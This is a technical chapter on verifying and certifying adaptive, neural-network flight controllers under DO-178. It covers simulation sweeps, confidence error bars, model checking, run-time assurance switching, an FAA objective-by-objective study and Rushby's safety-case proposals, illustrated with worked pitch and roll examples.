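Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues (2005), in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, rank simulators from a linear model on a desktop computer to a moving cockpit. They recommend using the cheapest one adequate for the test, but simple models leave out important effects. For example, a linear model cannot represent a stuck rudder, because the rudder adds a constant push to one side. Only the later stages use the real flight computer, which may handle numerical errors differently from a desktop computer.

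Engineers commonly pick several values for each uncertain parameter, such as airspeed, weight or control effectiveness, and simulate every combination. Three parameters with five values each need 5³ = 125 runs. (Jacklin's paper gives 243, which is 3⁵, the figure for five parameters with three values each.) If one run takes 20 seconds, the work grows as follows:

| Parameters, five values each | Runs | Time on one simulator |
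|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 3,125 | 17 hours |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 6 years |
| 15 | 31 billion | 19,000 years |

Jacklin treats this as a form of Monte Carlo analysis, a term that usually means choosing the values at random. With random values, the number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure engineers want to rule out, not on the number of parameters. If 3,000 runs produce no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand would fail. To lower that limit to one in a billion, they would need three billion runs. They would also need to know how likely each value is, which nobody knows for damage.

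NASA's Langley Research Center had a tool called RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation) that needed far fewer runs. It worked with an existing simulation of the aircraft and its controller. RASCLE found the direction in which changing the parameters reduced stability fastest and moved that way, instead of trying every combination. One simple way to find that direction is to change each parameter slightly in turn, which takes 11 runs for ten parameters. Twenty such steps would take 220 runs instead of 9.8 million.

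A successful search gives engineers a specific combination of values at which the controller fails. They learn much less if it finds nothing, because following the steepest slope can miss a failure in another direction. In the roll example with dynamic inversion, the corrections converged only if the aileron's true effectiveness was between zero and twice the modelled value. A search starting at 1.1 times the modelled value would move upwards, because convergence gets worse that way, and stop at 2. It would never reach the values below zero that represent a reversed aileron. A search starting at 0.9 would find that failure, but engineers do not know in advance how many starting points they need.

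NASA researchers also tried other ways of choosing test cases. The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test tool could run every combination of parameter values, choose values at random, or search the ranges with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the most promising cases. It scored each run against failure criteria set by the engineer. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a limited set of combinations and used machine learning to identify the parameter ranges that mattered most. Jacklin describes these tools as promising, but he reports no trial in which they found a fault that ordinary simulation had missed.

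Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, in *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, measure how far the parameters can vary before a controller breaks one of its requirements. The simplified pitch loop, for example, is stable as long as *bk* multiplied by the delay stays below about 1.57. With *bk* = 8 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the product is 0.8, so *bk* and the delay could both increase by 40 percent and the loop would still be stable.

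A figure like this can compare a fixed controller with an adaptive one if simulation can show whether each meets the requirements. In *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft*, Matsutani, Gibson and colleagues compared a transport aircraft's baseline controller with an adaptive version of it, using a verification method separate from the design. They paired each uncertain parameter with a manoeuvre for which it was critical.

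Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues object in *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control* that engineers cannot rely on the available models when the aircraft is highly uncertain. A 40 percent allowance for control effectiveness would not help if damage added a force missing from the model.

Jacklin also suggests testing the learning algorithm separately, on an invented aircraft model with one known solution. Engineers could then see whether the weights reach the right values and how sensor noise affects them. The test would reveal basic faults in the learning, but not how a network with more weights than it needs behaves on a real aircraft.

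### An error bar on the network's output

Nobody knows the correct weights during flight, so software cannot check the network against them. Researchers at Ames therefore developed the Confidence Tool to estimate the uncertainty in the network's output. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* explains that the tool calculates an error bar from the network's weights and the history of its training data. If its assumptions are right, the correct output has a 95 percent chance of lying within the error bar.

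The calculation is Bayesian: it starts from a range of plausible weights and narrows that range as data arrive. Suppose the network has one weight *w* and its output is *wv*, where *v* is the commanded roll acceleration. Before the network learns, engineers expect *w* to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network then learns from ten measurements at *v* = 2, each with a random error of standard deviation 1, which reduces the standard deviation of *w* to 0.15. The error bar is about ±0.6 at *v* = 2 but ±3 at *v* = 10, where the network has no training data.

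Gupta and Schumann tested the tool in three simulated F-15 runs, with a pilot command 1.5 seconds into each. With a healthy aircraft, the error bar widened while the network adapted and then narrowed again. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time, and the network's output and the error bar both became much larger. In one of these runs, the aircraft was close to its stability limit, the output oscillated widely, and confidence in it was very low.

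Gupta, Guenther and colleagues had similar results with a canard failure in NASA's F-15 simulator. The error bar was narrow before the failure, widened just after it, and narrowed again as the pilot's further stick movements gave the network more to learn from. However, a narrower error bar did not necessarily mean better handling. With the network on, the initial pitching disturbance was smaller for negative canard multipliers but not for positive ones. Even for the most negative multiplier, the aircraft responded to stick movements right after the failure the same way with the network on or off.

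NASA also tested the tool with the F-15's learning controller. The slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning* (Jacklin, 2006) show high confidence in the pitch axis and small control errors after a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator. In the 2006 flights, a pilot flying with a failure of that size rated the roll handling 7 when learning was on, mainly because of one weight in the pitch network. The slides do not identify the pilot or the task, so they may show a different run. Either way, an error bar on the pitch correction measures how well the network has learned that correction, not how the correction affects roll.

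Jacklin and colleagues note that the tool needs only two tuning parameters but cannot distinguish a local solution from the best one. Learning usually adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, so it can stop at a local solution, where every small change makes the error worse although much better weights exist elsewhere.

Gupta and Schumann suggest using the tool's output to start and stop learning and, with modifications, to guarantee a maximum network error for certification. However, confidence is lowest just after a failure, so a simple rule that stops learning at low confidence would stop it when the aircraft most needs to adapt. The guarantee is also a problem, because a 95 percent range leaves out the right answer one time in twenty. Reducing that to one in a billion would make the range about three times as wide if the errors follow a normal distribution, as Gupta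 and Schumann assume. Engineers would need an enormous amount of data to confirm that the assumption holds for such rare errors.

Schumann and Liu (2006) paired confidence levels for this type of network with a "validity index" for the dynamic cell structure, the F-15's earlier learning network. Both are statistical estimates of how far to trust each output.

### Detecting novelty and instability

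A group at West Virginia University worked on detecting abnormal conditions before they could cause errors in the network. Their novelty detector learns a boundary around data from normal flight and marks any new data outside it as novel. This can reveal a failure even if each sensor reading is normal by itself. For example, 3 degrees of aileron and a roll rate of 10 degrees per second may each be common, but a healthy aircraft would not settle at that roll rate with that much aileron.

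The novelty detector needs examples only of normal flight, so engineers do not have to predict the failures. But unusual data is not always dangerous, and an alarm cannot show whether the network will learn correctly from it, as an adaptive controller must after damage.

The same group used Lyapunov's method to monitor the learning. In 2003 Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues published a Lyapunov analysis of the network's stability. A monitor based on this idea calculates an energy-like measure of the learning error during flight and raises an alarm if the measure starts to grow. It has to use errors it can measure. It cannot use the Lyapunov function from the pitch-rate proof, because that function includes the difference between the current gain and the ideal gain, which is unknown during flight.

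Measured errors can be misleading. In the example with the faulty pitch-rate sensor, the error kept shrinking for about 15 minutes while the gain drifted towards instability. A monitor that checked only whether the error was shrinking would have raised no alarm until the oscillation began.

### Measuring stability margins in flight

Engineers can also measure how close an aircraft is to instability by moving its control surfaces slightly and recording the response. In the simplified pitch loop with *bk* = 2 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, if test software adds a small elevator oscillation at 2.5 cycles per second, the controller responds with an oscillation in step with the added one and about 13 percent as large. At 7.9 times the gain, the response would be as large as the original movement, and the oscillation could sustain itself. The gain margin is therefore 7.9, and engineers can find it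 without making the aircraft unstable.

NASA calculated stability margins during flights of the X-38, a prototype lifeboat for space station crews. To do this, the software added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies. Jacklin reports that the results agreed well with a nonlinear simulation and that the method made flight testing much more efficient. He suggests extending it to adaptive controllers.

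In *Tailored Excitation for Multivariable Stability-Margin Measurement Applied to the X-31A Nonlinear Simulation*, Bosworth and Burken point out that measuring stability margins over a wide range of frequencies requires a long test signal, and that an aircraft may not be able to hold a high angle of attack for that long. They shortened the test by moving several control surfaces at once, each at its own frequencies, as NASA later did on the F-15. NASA's *Real-Time Stability Margin Estimation for the X-48B Blended-Wing Body* describes a later tool that used signals designed to keep peak movements small, so that the test would not push the aircraft away from its flight condition.

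An adaptive controller may change while its stability margins are being measured. In the pitch loop, the phase margin depends on the response at about 0.3 cycles per second, or about three seconds per cycle. After a failure, the result could arrive too late to help and could describe a mixture of old and new gains. The test signal can also alter the learning, as the pilot's frequency sweep did on the F-15. Engineers can stop the learning during the test, but then they measure only the margins of a fixed controller. Xargay and colleagues describe analysis tools for nonlinear systems, comparable to those established for linear systems, as a missing step towards flight certification.

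### Checking every state

Model checking automatically explores every state a program can reach. Engineers describe the program as a set of states and write down what must never happen, such as two autopilot modes being active together. If the checker finds a violation, it gives the sequence of steps that led to it. Jacklin's slides list the capacity of these tools as about 10¹²⁰ states. Rockwell Collins used a model checker on the mode logic of a flight guidance system for business and regional jets.

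Mode logic has a limited number of states, but pitch rates and network weights vary continuously. Engineers have to round each of these quantities to a limited set of values before they can use model checking on them. Jacklin and colleagues describe a trial of this approach on a robotic vehicle, using the model checker Java PathFinder. They warn that coarse rounding can hide important states.

The drifting gain shows how this could happen. With a gain of 3 and a sensor error of 0.1, the gain rises by 0.0025 per second, or about 0.00003 per step at 80 steps a second. If the model rounds the gain to the nearest 0.1 after each step, the gain returns to 3 every time. The checker would report that the gain never changes, although the real gain would reach the unstable range in about 26 hours. Finer rounding helps but multiplies the number of states. With 100 possible values for each of its 23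 weights, the F-15's learning controller would have 10⁴⁶ combinations of weights, before counting the aircraft's motion.

Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, avoided rounding by working directly with the equations of a direct MRAC controller. He wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates with blanks, then used the program QEPCAD to check whether some values for the blanks would make the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions did.

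The earlier proof with a network illustrates the idea. If the approximation error is at most 0.4, the Lyapunov function is guaranteed to fall whenever the tracking error is above 0.2. A template would replace 0.4 with *A* and 0.2 with *B*, and algebra would show that the guarantee holds whenever *B* is at least *A*/2.

This approach improves on a proof by hand because a computer does the algebra and the assumptions are explicit. A certifier can then question whether the limit of 0.4 is realistic for a damaged aircraft, although the tool cannot be used to check this. The amount of calculation grows extremely quickly with the number of variables, so the approach suits a small model better than a controller with dozens of weights.

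Other automated tools check the code for errors, such as variables that the program uses before setting them or numbers too large for the computer to store. Jacklin and colleagues mention one that examined hundreds of thousands of lines of NASA spacecraft code in less than half an hour. Such tools also work on learning software, but a controller with no coding errors can still learn the wrong weights.

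The US Air Force studied these problems in a programme called Validation and Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems (VVIACS). A paper of the same name by Tallant, Bose and colleagues warned that advanced military control systems would strain existing certification methods because the systems' requirements, software and hardware were all unconventional. The Air Force followed VVIACS with Certification Techniques for Advanced Flight Critical Systems, which used model checking on an unmanned aircraft's flight software and found errors in the logic managing its redundant channels. This was a practical success, but that logic has a limited number of states, unlike a learning rule. In 2008 Jacklin cited VVIACS among the major efforts in the field.

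### Switching to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance reduces how much engineers have to prove about the learning. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller flies the aircraft with a simple, thoroughly checked controller as backup. Decision software switches to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Engineers have to verify the backup and the switch, but they can assume the complex controller might do anything. The F-15's safety monitors and conventional control laws followed a similar pattern.

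The switching point has to allow for the worst the learning controller could do. In the unstable aircraft example from the Lyapunov proof, *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *x* is the pitch rate and *u* is the control input from the elevator, here limited to 10 in either direction. The trusted controller, with a fixed gain of 3, can recover from any pitch rate below 10, because the elevator can still overcome the aircraft's tendency to diverge. If switching takes a tenth of a second and the learning controller applies full control in the wrong direction during that time, the decision software has to start the switch when the pitch rate reaches about 8.1.

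Now suppose damage makes the aircraft more unstable, so that *x*′ = 4*x* + *u*. The trusted controller's gain of 3 is no longer enough, so even a small pitch rate grows under its control. The elevator could still stop any pitch rate below 2.5, but only with a gain above 4. An adaptive controller might be learning such a gain when the decision software, still using the limit of 8.1, switches it off. Even if the software had detected the damage, it would have no safe choice, because the trusted controller would lose the aircraft and nobody has verified what the learning controller will do.

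Engineers could add more trusted controllers, each for a different kind of damage, but they would need to predict the damage and identify it in flight. They could also reverse the arrangement, letting the conventional controller fly until it was clearly failing and only then switching on the adaptive one. This would protect a healthy aircraft from faulty learning, unless the switch operated by mistake. After a real failure, however, the adaptive controller would have to start learning with the aircraft already out of control and no trusted controller to fall back on.

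## Where does adaptive software fit DO-178 badly?

Under DO-178, a proof or a test result counts only if it helps to satisfy one of the guidance's objectives. Between 2008 and 2016, several American studies examined where an adaptive controller would have trouble satisfying them. Jacklin reviewed the documents that a developer must produce. Engineers at Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) classified learning algorithms. Honeywell engineers, working with NASA for the FAA, compared one controller with each objective in turn. Jacklin and the Honeywell team both found that the code itself causes few special problems and that most of the trouble comes from writing requirements and tests for it.

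### Six topics out of 25

Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 topics and asked of each whether it would be harder for adaptive software than for conventional software. He answered "no" for 19 of them, including source code, design standards, configuration records and problem reports. The other six were:

- the performance requirements
- the software requirements, including derived ones, which cover such things as memory and computer speed
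- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification
- the life cycle data, which record how the developers produced the software

The count is a poor measure of the problem's size, because one missing requirement can do more damage than a dozen missing records. A vague requirement affects everything after it. DO-178B calls for developers to plan tests and set pass marks before they write any code, and they can't set a pass mark without knowing what the software should achieve. Jacklin writes that incomplete or poorly defined requirements are the most common reason software fails validation. With a conventional controller, this usually happens because somebody overlooked a test condition, but the engineers working on an adaptive one may have only a rough idea of what they want.

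If a requirement sets a gain margin of 2, engineers can check a conventional controller against it at each flight condition. For an adaptive controller, they also have to specify how soon after a failure the margin must return to 2, and what the pilot will have done in the meantime.

The certification plan and the life cycle data are on the list partly because the requirements and tests are also on it. Jacklin also blames the way control engineers work. They analyse a design, move straight to desktop simulation, try changes until something works, and then document the result without keeping a record of what failed. Adaptive controllers make this worse because engineers find workable adaptation gains largely by trial and error, so they can't write the settings into a test plan beforehand.

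He found another difficulty in DO-178B's advice on redundancy. Two programs can calculate the same quantity by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learning controllers may produce different outputs before reaching the same result, even when neither is faulty. In the earlier roll example, two sets of network weights gave matching outputs in a roll to one side but different outputs in a roll to the other. A program comparing them would report a fault, although both had learned correctly from the only manoeuvre used to train them.

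### Different jobs, different risks

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a report for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) surveyed adaptive control and artificial intelligence for civil aviation and identified the certification gaps for each category of approach. They see "serious barriers" to putting such software into service while certification depends on verifying all of its behaviour in advance. A conference paper by the same group, *Certification considerations for adaptive systems* (2015), concentrates on unmanned aircraft and proposes ways to reduce the difficulties, which it says "may make it possible" to overcome them.

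Wilkinson and colleagues show why it helps to separate the cases. They consider what the learning is for, and what could limit the harm if it goes wrong:

| Job of the learning software | Protection against a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Find trends in recorded aircraft data | A person can check the finding before acting on it |
| Plan a route in advance | A person can check the plan before using it |
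| Estimate a value that improves efficiency | The system can go back to a fixed value from the middle of a safe range |
| Estimate values from which a controller computes its gains | A fixed value may still be available, but the sudden change could upset the aircraft |
| Set a controller's gains directly | There may be no safe range and no backup |

Most of the controllers NASA flew belong in the last two rows. An airline could use learning software for maintenance or route planning without solving the problems of flight control.

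### One controller as a test case

The Honeywell engineers decided that adaptive systems were too varied for one general answer, so they chose an example. Their example was a flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with a model of the desired response and uses the difference to update its settings. It flies with fixed settings at first. A pilot's command, a detected failure or a signal from software that monitors the aircraft's health could then switch it to the learned settings.

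They left out gain scheduling, which ordinary DO-178 methods can handle, and networks whose weights do not change in flight. They also left out programs that rewrite their own code, because these seemed extremely hard to model. The example is therefore a fairly favourable case. A controller that acts on whatever it learns from take-off onwards would be harder to assess.

The team set two main safety requirements. The learned settings must stay within ranges that guarantee stability and controllability, and the control error must shrink almost to zero. These aims are sensible, but a tester would still need to know the ranges, how much error may remain and how many seconds the software has to reach that level.

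### Testing settings that nobody chose

A learned setting can take infinitely many values, even within fixed limits. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that developers cannot show by review, test or conventional analysis that all requirements hold for every value.

Airspeed can take infinitely many values and still be tested, so infinity alone does not explain the difficulty with adaptive software. Testers divide airspeed into equivalence classes, which are ranges of input that the software should treat alike. If the requirement specifies that the elevator limit changes at 300 knots, they can divide the range there and test one speed well below 300, one well above it and a few close to it.

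No requirement does this for learned settings. In the pitch example from the stability proof, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the aircraft is stable when the learned gain is between 1 and about 15. Testers could treat that range as one class. But if damage makes the aircraft four times as unstable, the stable range becomes 4 to about 13, so a gain of 3 is no longer in the safe class. With one gain, engineers can at least calculate the limits for each kind of damage they think of. With the 23 weights of the F-15's learning controller, they would need to find the boundary of a 23-dimensional region that changes with the damage.

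Wilkinson and colleagues suggest grouping settings by continuity, on the principle that similar settings produce similar behaviour. Engineers used this reasoning to limit what a pre-trained network could do between tested points. The principle is less useful near the edge of stability. In the pitch example, gains of 15.0 and 15.2 produce almost the same response at first, but one oscillation slowly dies out and the other slowly grows.

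Structural coverage has no equivalent for learned settings either. The rule that updates the pitch gain is a single line of code with no decisions in it:

new *k* = old *k* + *gxe*Δ*t*

Here Δ*t* is the time between updates. One test executes the whole line, so a coverage tool reports 100 percent whether the tester used a gain of 3 or 20.

DO-178C also has objectives for parameter data, which are numbers stored separately from the program. Developers have to show that the data file is correct and complete, and they could check a table of scheduled gains this way. Learned gains serve the same purpose as that table, but the controller writes them after take-off, so there is no finished file to inspect.

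Expected test results are another problem. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that testers often can't say what the output should be, because the controller's exact state has developed through learning and nobody can observe it. This is true of an aircraft in service, but it overstates the difficulty on the ground. They note in their appendix that the example controller is deterministic if its starting conditions, including the learned settings, are fully defined. A tester can load a gain of 3 and work out the next output, but can't know whether the gain will be 3 when something breaks.

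### Objective by objective

The appendix to the FAA study goes through the DO-178 objectives and gives the purpose of each, the reason it may be hard for the example controller, and methods that might satisfy it. These are some of the entries:

| Objective | Difficulty for the example controller |
|---|---|
| Break general requirements down into detailed ones | The detailed requirements may no longer guarantee stability and convergence |
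| Trace requirements to code | A complete trace may not show that the software does nothing unintended |
| Check use of memory and processing time | The worst case may depend on what the controller has learned |
| Test normal and abnormal conditions | Testers have to cover learned settings as well as inputs |
| Write correct test procedures | Expected results are hard to predict, both during learning and after it |
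| Measure structural coverage | Coverage of the code does not measure coverage of the learned settings |
| Qualify software tools | A tool may have to simulate behaviour that changes as the controller learns |

The memory and timing entry matters more for some designs than for others. The F-15's first learning network, the dynamic cell structure, added nodes as it learned, so its worst-case memory use and running time could increase during a flight. The later network had a fixed number of weights and did much the same arithmetic whatever their values. Engineers can avoid most of this problem by choosing a network that does not grow.

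The team thought some objectives would be, or might be, no harder to meet than usual, such as following coding standards, loading the program into the flight computer and keeping separate programs from interfering with each other. It also included explaining test discrepancies, which seems too optimistic, because a discrepancy is a difference between the actual and expected results, and the same appendix describes the expected result as hard to predict.

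The table is unfinished. The researchers ran short of resources and could not decide whether some objectives posed special difficulties. The entries on how software components exchange data and on extra code that a compiler adds describe the objectives but contain no assessment of the difficulty or a remedy. The example controller was only a block diagram. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend trying the method on a real controller with working code, through flight test.

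### Five safety objectives

Because DO-178 takes its requirements as given, the Honeywell engineers wanted more of the work to happen earlier, during the design of the whole flight control system. They proposed five safety objectives for that stage:

1. **Stable learning by design.** Engineers prove that the learning is stable and converges. They write down the assumptions, the allowed range of learned settings and the longest acceptable learning time.
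2. **Stable learning in flight.** Monitors check that the assumptions still hold and that the controller stays within its limits. If it does not, recovery software takes over.
3. **Control only when appropriate.** The adaptive controller takes part only when the aircraft needs it.
4. **Smooth changes of control.** The software blends from one controller to the other so that the aircraft does not jolt.
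5. **No learning from noise.** The settings stay put when the aircraft's motion contains nothing useful to learn.

The proposed techniques include dead zones for the fifth objective and limits on learned settings for the second. Both techniques had blocked useful learning on the F-15. The team also suggests using NASA's Confidence Tool to decide when the adaptive controller should act. But the tool's confidence is lowest just after a failure, which is also a drawback of using it to stop learning.

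The engineers would let the controller learn before the trigger to make the change of control smoother. It would then not need test movements of the control surfaces to start learning after a failure. But the settings it learns beforehand are for the undamaged aircraft, and sudden damage can make them wrong.

The trigger may be the weakest part of the example. In his slides on adaptive control, Rushby calls an automatic switch to an adaptive controller after damage "impossible to certify in my view", and he thinks pilots would never use a manual one. He doesn't prove this, but no approved system existed as a counterexample. If he is right, the example controller could not meet the objective of acting only when appropriate. Leaving the adaptive controller on all the time would avoid the switch, but developers would then have to show that it is safe on every normal flight as well.

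For the first objective, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend controllers with proven stability, such as L1 adaptive control. They largely accept its claimed guarantees, although other specialists dispute its advantages. They are more careful about the models behind the proofs. They recommend a model that works in discrete time steps, as a flight computer does, whereas many proofs treat time as continuous.

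Despite these difficulties, they see promise in DO-178C, though they consider DO-178B inadequate for adaptive systems. DO-178C's supplements let developers replace some testing with mathematical analysis, including formal methods, which use logic to prove properties of software. They see no need for a major change to the regulations. The three Honeywell engineers, Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), had already argued in *Final Report, Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* that the main task is to develop correct and complete requirements.

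That conclusion depends on methods that did not exist at the time. The 2016 study lists equivalence classes and a coverage measure for learned settings as subjects for future research, and warns that some of the necessary analysis tools were missing. The study may be right that the regulations leave room for an adaptive controller, but a developer would still have had no established way to produce the evidence needed to certify one.

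### Can ordinary methods reach Level A?

Some software developers thought the problem was exaggerated. Jacklin reports their argument that the methods already in use for conventional software can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. He cites a presentation by Santhanam at a NASA and FAA software conference in July 2005, *Can Adaptive Flight Control Software be Certified to DO-178B Level A?*

There is a good case for this position. Suppose the controller is required to add *gxe*Δ*t* to the gain at every update. With *g* = 1, *x* = 2, *e* = 0.5 and 80 updates a second, the gain should rise by 0.0125. A tester starts with a gain of 3, runs the code and checks for 3.0125. A reviewer can trace the requirement to one line of code and to this test, and other tests can check large numbers, negative numbers and faulty inputs. An independent engineer can repeat all of it. Nothing about this line of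 code prevents a developer from meeting the Level A objectives for it.

These checks are also unavoidable. Engineers implement adaptive systems in software, so any route to approval has to deal with the software, as Rushby (2008) points out in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*.

But the tests show only that the code follows the update rule. In the earlier example, where a gain drifted into instability, every update would have passed because the code added exactly what the requirement specified.

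Jacklin accepts that developers could write all the documents DO-178B asks for, including requirements and test methods for an adaptive controller. He objects that there is no precedent for judging them. So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Developers can verify the learning code itself to Level A by ordinary methods. Whether the settings it learns will be safe depends on the requirements the code implements, and ordinary methods help much less with those.

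### "Recover roll control after surface damage"

Many people would want an adaptive controller to meet the requirement "Recover roll control after surface damage." This describes the purpose well, but it isn't a valid requirement yet. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that under the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, a requirement is valid only if there is some way to verify it. A tester given this one would not know what to damage, what to measure or when to stop timing.

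In the simplified roll example, each of the two ailerons produces a roll acceleration of 5 degrees per second squared for every degree it moves, and can move 15 degrees either way.

Adaptive control is supposed to handle damage that nobody listed in advance, so it is better for a requirement to specify the effect on the aircraft than the particular failure. A jammed aileron removes half of the roll control and may also push the aircraft steadily to one side. Suppose the pilot still needs a roll acceleration of 20 in either direction. The working aileron can produce at most 75, which leaves 55 to oppose the steady push. An aileron jammed at 11 degrees produces a push of 55, so no software could meet the requirement if the aileron jammed at a larger angle.

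**Recovery.** The requirement also needs an accuracy and a deadline. A first testable version might be:

> With aileron effectiveness between 50 and 100 percent of normal and a steady rolling disturbance of up to 55 degrees per second squared, the aircraft shall produce any commanded roll acceleration up to 20 degrees per second squared in either direction. The roll acceleration shall be within 1 degree per second squared of the command no more than three seconds after the damage.

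This version can distinguish a good design from a bad one. Suppose the controller makes ten corrections a second, an aileron jams at 11 degrees, and the pilot is trying to keep the wings level. If each correction moves the controller's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest inversion error, recovery takes about eight seconds and the controller fails. At three-tenths of the way, recovery takes 2.5 seconds and it passes. The faster setting becomes unstable if the ailerons are more than about 6.7 times as effective as the model predicts, compared with 20 times for the slower one, but both limits are far outside what the requirement covers.

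The controller that passes would still be unacceptable, because the jammed aileron rolls the aircraft about 70 degrees during those 2.5 seconds. The calculation leaves out natural damping and conventional feedback, which would both reduce the angle. The requirement limited acceleration but not bank angle. Engineers can add a bank limit once they notice the omission, but they noticed this one because the example is simple enough to calculate by hand. Wilkinson and colleagues know of no reliable sign that a set of requirements is complete.

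Other gaps are harder to close with a number:

- **Learning history.** The requirement does not specify what the controller has learned before the damage. Even a test that starts from zero may mislead, because both sets of weights in the earlier example would pass a test in one direction only. Testers therefore need sequences of manoeuvres, and nobody has a measure of how many are enough.
- **Activation.** Someone has to decide whether the controller is always on or waits for the pilot. Jacklin suggests that pilot activation might allow certification at a lower level, with the software counted as an aid. He compares it to a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft with a button for levelling the wings, which could recover from 75 degrees of bank. Its approval was as part of an autopilot, not as an automatic adaptive controller. A pilot who has just lost an aileron may not have time to look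 for a button.
- **Handling.** The American rules require that a pilot can control combined rolling and yawing oscillations "without requiring exceptional pilot skill". The draft mentions neither yaw nor the pilot. On the F/A-18, accurate tracking had not guaranteed good handling.
- **Actual damage.** A torn aileron may flap, so that its push changes from moment to moment. The draft covers only a steady push. Engineers can widen it to include a varying one, but they then need limits on how fast and how far it varies, and there is little data from which to choose them.
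- **Damage outside the limits.** If an aileron jams at 14 degrees, the controller cannot meet the requirement. It may still be the best hope of getting the aircraft down, or it may make matters worse. The requirement has to state whether it should carry on.

The test itself would also need approval. Developers can't realistically test an airliner with an aileron torn off, so most of the evidence would come from simulation. DO-178B allows credit for high-fidelity simulation, but Jacklin stresses that the developer must prove the simulation is accurate enough. Engineers can check a simulation of a healthy aircraft against flight data, but for a wing with a piece missing they may have only wind-tunnel tests of the damage they chose to model.

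Narrowing the requirement would make all of this easier, because the controller would have less to do and the tests could be more specific. Jacklin recommends this as one of two ways forward, the other being to monitor the controller in flight. If engineers limited the roll requirement to single ailerons jammed at known angles, they could probably verify it. They could probably also meet it without learning, by detecting the jam and selecting gains stored for it before the flight.

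## Could a safety case supply what DO-178 lacks?

A developer who meets every DO-178 objective has shown that the learning code matches its requirements, but still has to persuade the authority that whatever the code learns will be safe. A safety case is a document that argues this directly. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) describes its parts as claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

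NASA did not write its check of the F-15's structural loads as a safety case, but the check has the same parts. The claim is that a wrong command from the network cannot break the aircraft. The evidence is the set of simulated hardovers. The argument is that those simulations are enough because pilots will fly only the planned manoeuvres, the floating limiter will work, and a predicted load below 80 percent of the design limit leaves room for error. A reviewer can then question each reason, including whether that margin is large enough. In 2006, aileron loads predicted at no more than 70 percent reached 84 percent. The same proportional error would turn a prediction of 80 percent into 96 percent.

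*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) traces safety cases to Britain, where they followed inquiries into several petrochemical disasters. British authorities later adopted them for defence equipment and air traffic control. The developer and the authority negotiate the form each safety case takes, and independent assessors judge the result.

### Rushby's argument

Rushby proposed safety cases for adaptive systems in several papers and talks. His *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) had already called for new approaches to certification in general.

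Rushby thinks that when committees decide what evidence a standard such as DO-178 should require, they construct a general safety case for a whole class of systems. But they seldom write the argument down. Holloway (2015) later set out to uncover the argument implicit in DO-178C in *Explicate ’78*.

An unwritten argument can work well if each new system resembles earlier ones. Airliners are fairly similar, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart. Investigators study every accident, and committees use the lessons in the next edition of the guidance. Rushby also suspects that some of the good safety record comes from the manufacturers' long experience and caution, which the guidance does not capture. No adaptive controllers were in airline service, so the committees had no comparable record to learn from.

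His second point is that DO-178 deals with correctness, not safety. Engineers analyse hazards for the aircraft and its systems, but stop at the top-level software requirements. Below that, they only have to show that the code matches those requirements. This is sensible for a conventional controller, because code that matches safe requirements is safe. But the requirements for an adaptive controller are deliberately incomplete, since it will learn some of its behaviour in flight.

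Rushby therefore wants engineers to continue the hazard analysis into the software. They would ask what harm the learning could do and what would prevent it, instead of whether the network is "correct". In his slides *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (2008), he calls it unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way of writing software and then apply DO-178B to it. His proposal would fit the existing system, in which the manufacturer already proposes how to show compliance. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommended a safety case in their study for the FAA.

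For a controller that adapts all the time, Rushby suggests proving that the aircraft is safe for any values of the learned settings, so that learning affects only performance. In the earlier pitch example with a delay of 0.1 seconds, engineers could limit the gain to between 1 and 15, where the aircraft is stable. They would also have to show that the aircraft stays safe as the gain changes within that range. This would be a strong argument for an undamaged aircraft, but damage can change which gains are stable.

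### Monitors taken from the argument

If the controller adapts only after damage, the main concern is the switch that turns it on. Rushby's idea is to base that switch on the safety case for the conventional controller. He writes the core of a safety case as

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *C*

which means that if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are true, system *S* satisfies claim *C*. One assumption might be that the ailerons have at least half their normal effect. Software can check this in flight by comparing aileron movements with the aircraft's response. While the assumption holds, the conventional controller keeps control. If it fails, the argument for the conventional controller no longer applies, and there is a better case for trying the adaptive one. Existing tools can generate such monitors automatically from a formal statement of the assumption.

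Rushby expects less benefit from monitoring the detailed software requirements, because certified code usually meets them even when the system is failing. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier had control. It was generating the correct pump commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A monitor checking that the pumps ran at least once an hour could have found the problem, while one checking the computer's detailed software requirements would not have.

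A requirement needs a deadline because a monitor can never establish that something will not eventually happen. Software cannot determine that a requirement to "recover roll control" has been violated, but it can check whether the aircraft has recovered within three seconds.

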